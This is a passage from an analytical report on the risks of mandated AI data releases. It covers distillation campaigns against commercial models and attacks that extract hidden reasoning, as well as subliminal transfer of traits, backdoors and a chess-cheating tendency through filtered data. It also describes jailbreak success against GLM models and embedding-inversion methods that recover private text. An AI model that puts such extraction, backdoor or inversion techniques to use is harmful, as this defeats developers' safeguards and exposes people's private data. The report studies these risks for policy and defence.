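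The 1,000 examples cannot contain much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest they have such a large effect because the base model's original training had already covered the relevant material, and training on the traces improved its ability to use that material. If so, the student model's original training limits what it can gain, and a file of traces is most useful to someone who already has a capable base model. This limit offers little protection now, since capable models are free to download.

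The most relevant experiment of 2026 tests how much a full reasoning trace adds to a summary of it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, defends the company's practice of showing users only summaries. Its researchers took two copies of one student model and a teacher of the "Astra" class, OpenAI's most capable, and had the teacher do programming and defensive security work. One student trained on the summaries and the other on the full traces. Both then had a little reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives their scores on two security tests:

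| Test and condition | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest thinking budget | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after it, largest budget | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after it, small budget | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after it, largest budget | 30.6 | 38.4 |

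Training on full traces helped when the students could reason at length, using up to about 520,000 weighted tokens. With about 16,000, the student trained only on summaries did better on ExploitBench. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces limits the transfer of ability, and the figures support that for long tasks. But a student trained without full traces could still reach most of the final score. The comparison does not separate the ability gained from the summaries from what the student already had or gained through reinforcement learning, so it gives little reason to think that a file without traces would be harmless.

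### The campaigns of 2026

Chinese companies have been training on the outputs of American models on a very large scale, if the American developers' accounts are right. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, while MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

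Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, reports much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
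| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, but that is not the number of training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and uses these campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, based on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

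Two cases in the September report are directly relevant to published files. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to record its customers' questions to American models and the answers. Both companies were willing to spend money and effort on logs of questions that someone else had chosen, and a released dataset of conversations would contain the same kind of logs.

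On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a smaller, more specialised campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. It linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence. OpenAI has not said how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded, but even a tenth of them would have yielded more traces than Muennighoff and colleagues used.

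### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

The US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made the strongest claim about these campaigns in a joint advisory on 8 September. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the allegations against each company, including that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

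The advisory infers that distillation is the core from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. It does not compare a Chinese model with a version trained without the American data, which is what one would need to measure the contribution. Its account of DeepSeek, the best-known case, also has a problem with dates. It lists twelve American models from which DeepSeek drew data "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Eight of the twelve models came out after that:

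- Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared between February and May 2025.
- Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared between July and September 2025.

Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek's updated R1, issued on 28 May 2025, could have used data from the first group, though Claude Sonnet 4 was then only six days old. V3.1, released in August, and V3.2, released later in the year, could have used the second group. The list is therefore possible if "R1 and V3" means the two families and all their updates. The stated period still doesn't fit, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

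This reading also weakens the advisory's claim about training cost. The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data acquired through distillation. But that figure comes from the V3 technical report of December 2024, so it cannot have omitted the cost of copying models that did not yet exist. Of the twelve models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. Two of the others, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the names of any OpenAI product. The list also lacks o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that DeepSeek would have had most reason to copy for the first R1.

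DeepSeek's results suggest that it could produce reasoning ability without copying another model's reasoning traces. It reported that reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning examples from a teacher model, raised the score of R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam. The base model's training data may still have included outputs from American models, since the web already contained a lot of ChatGPT's text.

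Some of the entries for Moonshot are also odd. One is GPT-oss-20b, which nobody needs fraudulent accounts to distil because OpenAI published its weights under a licence that lets anyone use the model. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, but in its September report Anthropic describes only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. The government may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

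Outside critics had doubts before the advisory appeared. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* for Interconnects when Anthropic made its accusations in February. He argues that the number of exchanges is a crude measure of their effect and that a teacher model's outputs can even make a student model worse. The 150,000 exchanges then attributed to DeepSeek were few for a company of its size. Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models.

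The point about DeepSeek's volume is out of date, because the September figure of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is about 80 times the earlier number. Lambert's more general argument still holds. A small number of exchanges can be enough, as the 2025 experiments show, and a large number may add little if the exchanges are repetitive or poorly suited to the student model.

The answer also depends on the stage of training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 useful tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models before refining them. But 151 million exchanges would be an enormous supply for the refining stage, where DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its student models. American outputs were probably important to several companies at that stage. The published evidence does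 not show that they are the core of Chinese AI development, and a student model also needs pretraining, engineering and reinforcement learning to benefit from them.

### Defences that stop at publication

American developers have since made their services harder to distil. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut data harvesting by around 90 to 99 per cent. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests set off a false alarm, according to 日本時事新聞, but some developers had to redesign their software, and Anthropic charges for requests it blocks.

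OpenAI's November results are more detailed. It had six AI models play the attacker and try to extract hidden reasoning, adapting their approach as they went:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% success | 0.2% success |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% success | 0.9% success |

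The two columns differ in the model as well as the safeguards, so the safeguards alone do not explain the improvement. OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Unlike Anthropic, it did not report how often it blocks legitimate requests.

Hiding reasoning traces to block distillation also hurts honest users. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Without the trace, a bad process may run longer before anyone notices.

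These defences depend on control of a live service. Developers watch for accounts that behave alike, withhold the model's reasoning and, if they follow the agencies' advice, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Once a dataset is public, there are no accounts to watch. The developer can withhold reasoning only by removing it before publication, which a mandate might forbid. It also can't give worse answers only to distillers, because everyone downloads the same file. Answers bad enough to harm a model trained on them would also harm the research that the release was meant to help.

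A public file becomes more useful to a distiller as the defences on a service improve. In July 2026, a company that could collect millions of exchanges a day had little need of one. If harvesting has really fallen by 90% or more, a free dataset from the same model would provide exchanges that are now difficult to get. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends partly on how well the developer protects everything else.

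### What would 20 million ordinary conversations be worth?

If a mandate obliged a developer to publish 20 million conversations between a leading chatbot and its users, with private details removed, the release would be comparable in size to the targeted campaigns. The number has a precedent in a copyright case, where a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs, although not to make them public. The release would exceed the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, and a conversation usually contains several exchanges. It would be smaller than an early stage of Alibaba's campaign, which CyberScoop puts at 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have collected 20 million in a week.

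An ordinary conversation would be much less useful for copying a model than one a distiller designed. Distillers send thousands of variations on hard tasks in coding, analysis and tool use, and they try to get the model's reasoning. The public asks for recipes, translations and help with emails, which a free model already handles well. From most of the released file, a capable student model would learn only the chatbot's style, much as earlier students did from ChatGPT's answers in 2023. The file would contain no full reasoning traces unless the rule required them, and distillers could not use it to grade the student's work.

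The file would still contain much useful material. If only 1 per cent of the conversations included a difficult problem and a good answer, it would hold 200,000 such examples, more than Anthropic at first attributed to DeepSeek and 200 times as many as the s1 model needed. Users also leave clues about the quality of answers when they thank the model, complain or report that the code did not run. A developer with a modest budget could use an open model to pick out the promising conversations.

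The prompts in a published dataset may be more valuable than the answers. Xiaomi saved its own users' sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anyone could similarly run published prompts through an openly released model that shows its reasoning, and get traces that the original developer never disclosed. A mandate to publish the prompts without the answers would therefore limit copying of the developer's own model, but people could still use the prompts to distill other models.

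How much harm a release adds depends on how far the chatbot is ahead of the best free model. Where the gap is small, people can already collect similar answers, with traces, from a model they run themselves, as *OpenThoughts* did. A release from the most capable model of its day would help them more. It would help small developers most, since they cannot run a network of thousands of accounts. Helping small developers is also one of the benefits that supporters of a mandate want. The advantage fades as newer models appear. MiniMax switched to a new version of Claude within a day, which suggests that distillers quickly lose interest in older models.

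### Policy against distillation, and whether it is theft

US policy is moving towards tighter control of model outputs. In April 2026, the White House published a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy. ASIS International quotes his allegation that campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". According to Fudan University (2026), by May both chambers of Congress were advancing related bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating their defences through the Frontier Model Forum. The proposals in Congress include H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract the abilities of American models.

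Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as an effort to recast a widely accepted technique as "intellectual property theft". China's Ministry of Commerce took a similar position when it rejected the joint advisory on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. American developers do not dispute that the technique is legitimate. OpenAI acknowledged legitimate uses in a February memo, quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, but said it does not let others use its outputs to build imitation frontier models.

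Much of the alleged conduct would be wrong even if distillation were acceptable. Using stolen credit cards and false identities is fraud, and passing customers' private data to another company without telling them probably breaks privacy law. It is harder to say whether the copying itself is theft. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so a chatbot's answers probably can't be copyrighted. A developer can more plausibly claim its model's hidden reasoning as a trade secret, because it takes steps to hide that reasoning. Otherwise it must rely mainly on its terms of service. OpenAI's revised terms, in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to make training data, set tasks or grade answers for a competing model.

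A sharing mandate would undo most of these protections for whatever it covered. A trade secret ends when its owner publishes it, even under legal compulsion. Terms of service bind customers, but people can download a public file without becoming customers. If the mandate also required a permissive licence, training a rival model on the file would be authorised distillation, which involves no fraud and would not violate a sanctions law. A legislature that wanted both a sharing mandate and a sanctions law would have to decide which outputs were too valuable to publish. A single country's mandate could make outputs available everywhere, because a dataset released to comply with European law would be just as easy to download in China.

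## Do dangerous abilities pass through harmless-looking data?

A developer required to share a dataset could first remove every answer that would help someone cause serious harm. A model trained on the remaining data might still become better at dangerous tasks, because skill gained on harmless problems can carry over to dangerous ones. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking answers closed about 40 per cent of the gap in ability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field.

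The student may also lack the teacher's refusals. Developers train chatbots on examples of declining dangerous requests, and many also check requests and answers with separate filters, which stay on the developer's servers. Screening removes most of the refusals from the data, because the screener deletes the whole exchange when a request is dangerous. In the remaining examples, the model almost always helps.

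### Traits carried by numbers

A student model can even pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper the following year. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about the animal, on those examples. They then asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

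When the animal was a wolf, the share of a Qwen model's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent with Qwen's standard opening instruction in both training and testing. The share reached 97.9 per cent with an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The effect is inconsistent. A preference for dolphins did not pass on, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning for any animal. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen. Other researchers have since passed on malicious personas in this way.

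Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, a small change in weights, Δ, gives the teacher its trait. On any given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. If a student with the original weights takes one training step to reduce its squared error against the teacher, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

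Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the step cannot take the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually takes it some of the way there. If the student started from different weights, its *J* would be different and the argument would guarantee nothing.

Only a few of the numbers seem to carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the transfer to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removed the effect.

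### Does the student need the same base model?

A dataset from a closed commercial model would be much safer in this respect if only copies of that model could pick up its hidden traits. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer. An OLMo student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for dogs named dogs in 13.2 per cent of its answers, up from 11.9 per cent before training. With an OLMo teacher and a Qwen student, the preferences for cats, dogs and tigers all fell.

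Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base model is not strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small student models on number sequences and counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
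|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

The number of successes was far above chance in every row, but transfer between different models was usually very small. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest cross-model results often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability.

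The two groups also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when they removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the numbers in training, with the wolf preference falling from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so transfer can occur without LoRA. It may still be much weaker in the large, heavily trained models that people use.

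The risk of subliminal transfer from a public dataset therefore depends on who can get the teacher's base model. Outsiders don't have the base models behind Claude or GPT-6, so number-like data from those systems should pass little on to the models they train. The developers are more exposed, since they may train a later model from the same base on their own published data. Users of datasets written by open models are also more exposed. *OpenThoughts*, for example, got its best results from an open Qwen teacher, and many developers build their students on Qwen.

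Ordinary prose may be less safe than lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through text, even though researchers had filtered out mentions of those preferences. Prose carries much more meaning than numbers do, so a filter is more likely to miss something.

### From a favourite animal to a skill

A model's liking for wolves is harmless, and a one-line instruction can produce it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills and more complicated behaviour could also pass from one model to another. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had this "teacher" answer 11,000 unrelated everyday instructions. They filtered out anything about counting or spelling and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters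 rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the teacher. None of the written instructions the researchers tried raised the original model's accuracy above 29.8 per cent.

The same transfer failed when the teacher and student had different base models. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5 per cent after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 per cent after training on those of a Qwen model that had not learned to count. Direct training raised the student's score to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn the task.

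Qwen could already count letters a little, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill that the student lacked entirely. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher learned to answer in the right format, four whole numbers, but its predictions were worthless. When the training data also included the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, the student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's predictions and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula.

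Probabilities also helped to pass on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French if the prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 of its number sequences, with probabilities, answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when the prompt included a woman's name and never when it included a man's. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 4.5 million sequences and never exceeded 17 per cent. In a third test, students trained on numbers and probabilities from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

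Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that the effect matters in commercial practice. Still, the results give a mandate's drafters a practical reason to leave token probabilities out of the data developers must share. Sharing only the 32 highest probabilities at each token would protect a model's last layer, but it would pass on any hidden traits more effectively than sharing the text alone.

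### Safeguards in models accused of distillation

In February, Anthropic stated that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, and in October it named Zhipu as an example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the alleged distillation as an attempt, made while Zhipu was developing GLM-5.3, its latest model.

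The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the previous version. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added a published jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

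GLM-5.3 seems to be more capable and easy to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, found that the model could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but an outside security firm, Irregular, also found considerable ability. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

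These tests cannot show whether distillation caused the models' behavior. A developer can add refusals after distillation by training on its own examples, so weak safeguards may reflect Zhipu's priorities. GLM-5.2's refusals must have come from either Zhipu's own training or the teachers' answers. In any case, Zhipu publishes its models' weights, and CAISI notes that people who run such a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. The same would be true of a student trained on a public dataset.

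The dates also raise doubts about the source of the ability. The Zhipu campaign in Anthropic's September report took place in June and July. GLM-5.2 already matched the cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, when Zhipu released it on 16 June, so the campaign probably came too late to explain that ability. Earlier campaigns may have contributed, since the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens by the middle of the year. The June and July exchanges could have helped with GLM-5.3, but nobody has published a comparison with a version trained without them.

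### What would a screened dataset add?

Anyone who wants a capable model without working safeguards can already download one. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2, which has published weights, scored 21.4 per cent, and CAISI later measured 32 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which also has published weights. Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 38.1 per cent and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

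A dataset from a teacher no better than GLM-5.3 would add little cyber risk. One from a much stronger model might add more, though a student gets only part of its teacher's ability and the advantage would probably last months rather than years. Each hazard needs its own baseline, because open models may be further behind in some fields than in cybersecurity.

The risk also depends on the data's subject. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that general science data improved hazardous ability much less than data from closely related fields did. Ordinary conversations about recipes and emails are therefore a minor concern, but a large collection of expert answers from a field next to a hazardous one deserves close attention even if every answer is harmless. Harmless data also improved hazardous ability less than openly harmful data did, so conventional screening is still worth doing.

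A publisher could go further and screen by topic, removing whole areas close to a hazard along with the harmful items. The difference between general and related data suggests that this would help, although it is not a direct test of such a filter. Researchers would also lose some of the most useful scientific material. For cybersecurity, the loss might be too great to accept, because writing exploits draws on ordinary programming skill, and programming examples account for much of a dataset's value.

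Screening data by topic would not catch a trait hidden in number sequences. Generating the data with a model that never had the dangerous trait would be safer. Auditors may also be able to look for such a trait directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that recovers a teacher's trait from the training data, and introduces another that identifies it from the changes in the student's weights.

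### Measuring the contribution of one dataset

Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, whether existing open models offer the same help, and which kinds of access matter most. Testers could study the first three questions for a single dataset before its release. They would train copies of a capable open model on three files of the same size: the proposed release, a version screened by topic, and the same prompts with answers from the best open model. They would then measure each copy's hazardous abilities and refusals, and repeat the training several times to separate real differences from noise.

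The student trained on the third file, from the open model, provides the baseline. Suppose the untrained copy scores 20 on a test of hazardous ability, the student of the open model scores 28, and the student of the proposed release scores 31. Training on the release raised the score by 11 points, but 8 of those were already available from the open model, so the release adds 3. If the student of the topic-screened version scored 29, screening would have removed 2 of those 3 points. OpenAI's November comparison of reasoning summaries with full traces had no such baseline, because both students learned from OpenAI's own model.

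The refusal tests would need to include long practical tasks as well as blunt questions, since GLM-5.2 did well on one kind and badly on the other. Testers should also use students from more than one model family, including the teacher's own base model where possible, or they could miss subliminal transfer. CAISI already downloads open models and runs cyber and biology tests on its own servers, so most of the extra work would be training the students.

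## What do published embeddings give away?

An embedding represents a text as a vector, or list of numbers, so a file of embeddings contains no answers for a student model to imitate and no sentences for a screener to check. But people can work back from the vectors to the text, which researchers call embedding inversion. This is possible because texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, the same property that search relies on. Many organisations nevertheless treat embeddings as safer to store than the text itself, because nobody can read a name or a telephone number directly from a vector.

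The usual measure of how similar two vectors *a* and *b* are is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose a hidden sentence has the embedding (3, 4), in a toy model with only two numbers. An attacker tries a sentence about tax returns and gets (5, 0), which has a similarity of 0.6 to the hidden embedding. A sentence about hot water gets (4, 3), with a similarity of 0.96. The attacker learns that the hidden sentence is closer to hot water than to tax, and can change a word and try again. When embeddings have hundreds of numbers, two different texts almost never share one, so a guess that reaches 1 is almost certainly right.

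### Guessing and correcting

There are too many possible sentences for an attacker to try them all. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) presented vec2text, a method that learns to guess well using two language models. The first model writes a rough guess from the embedding of the hidden text. The second takes that guess, its embedding, the hidden text's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better version. The attacker then embeds the new version and repeats the correction. In one example, the first guess had the right name for a German artist but the wrong birthplace and date of birth. After four rounds of correction, every word and comma was right.

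Vec2text recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR, an open model. It used up to 50 rounds of correction and kept several candidates at each round. With a single candidate, it recovered 41 per cent. Exact recovery falls quickly as passages get longer. For text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial OpenAI model, the rate was 61 per cent at 32 tokens and 8 per cent at about 81, although the reconstructions of the longer passages still had most of the right words.

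Text reconstructed from an embedding can reveal sensitive details even when the reconstruction is inexact. Morris and colleagues embedded the first 32 tokens of hospital notes that contained invented patient names. They recovered only 26 per cent of these excerpts exactly, but 89 per cent of the full names.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main GTR experiment and recovered 94 per cent. They also found that an inversion model works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The one for ada-002, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered 8 per cent of the 81-token passages and 5 per cent of the 32-token ones. When they embedded leaked passwords, it recovered 36 per cent of the easy ones, 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones. A password such as "lamborghin1" has little meaning, so these embeddings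 must preserve some spelling as well.

### Attacks that need less

Vec2text needs a separate inversion model for each embedding model. Training one took millions of texts with their embeddings and up to two days on four graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method, ZSinvert, that avoids this separate training. An ordinary language model proposes likely next words, and the attacker keeps the 30 partial sentences whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The language model then paraphrases the best result, again guided by similarity to the target. Finally, a correction model refines the wording. The attacker trains this model once and can reuse it for any embedding model.

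ZSinvert takes about 90 seconds per passage on one graphics processor. Its reconstructions are less exact than vec2text's, with a word-overlap score of 50 to 60 out of 100, but the score stays near 50 for passages of 16 to 128 tokens. In a test on emails from the energy company Enron, the reconstructions leaked information about 82 to 92 per cent of the emails, depending on the embedding model. This measure is generous because it counts every email for which GPT-4 judged that the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original.

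Both methods require the attacker to query the embedding model, which may be easy to identify even if the publisher doesn't name it. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified a search system's embedding model from a list of candidates without seeing any embeddings. They sent odd queries, such as random strings of letters, and compared the documents the system returned with those each candidate would retrieve. Someone with a published file could simply embed one text known to be in it with each candidate and check which result matches the file.

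Even a secret embedding model would not be enough. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without any text that has passed through both. Their method, vec2vec, relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns. It trains a translator on two unrelated piles of embeddings, subject to three main conditions:

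- A second network, trained to spot translations, must be unable to tell them from genuine embeddings of the known model.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back must return roughly the original.
- Texts that were close together before translation must still be close afterwards.

Translation is more accurate when the attacker has more embeddings from the unknown model. In one test, the translation's nearest neighbour among 8,192 candidates was the correct one 92 per cent of the time with a million embeddings, 81 per cent with 50,000, and only 1 per cent with 10,000. A large public release would therefore help an attacker more than a small leak. After translation, ZSinvert extracted information about as many as 80 per cent of a sample of 50 Enron emails, but only for some pairs of models, and again as judged by an AI. Translation was much less reliable on medical records,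 where it found the right match every time for some pairs of models and in 1 per cent of cases for others.

### Recovery from commercial models in 2026

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested vec2text on two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR for comparison. They trained new inversion models on about 8.8 million web passages, then tried to recover 800 texts of each of five kinds. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words. The table gives the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces.

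| Kind of text | GTR (768 numbers) | mistral-embed (1,024 numbers) | text-embedding-3-small (1,536 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Many of the other reconstructions were close. Every kind of prose averaged above 87 with all three models, on a scale of similarity in meaning that runs to 100. Code scored between 47 and 68.

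Morris and colleagues had tested one commercial model, ada-002. The attack recovered nearly half of the health-related instructions from one of its successors, text-embedding-3-small, which weakens any argument that the newer models are safer. GTR, on which researchers have tested many attacks and defences, was the hardest of the three models to invert exactly, so a defence that looks adequate on GTR may be weaker on a commercial model. The attack also recovered a fifth of the paraphrases word for word, which suggests that embeddings preserve some of a text's wording as well as its meaning.

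The study does not contradict the 92 per cent from 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed five corrections instead of 50 and followed one candidate at a time. They also trained their inversion models on passages of up to 128 tokens, and Seputis and colleagues found that this can hurt recovery of short texts. A more determined attacker would probably do better. The health figure needs more caution because the texts were instructions containing words such as "symptom" and "doctor", not patient records, and many may follow stock patterns that are easy to guess. The study did not test the inversion model without the real embedding, so its results don't distinguish such guesses from leakage.

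### Copying the embedding model

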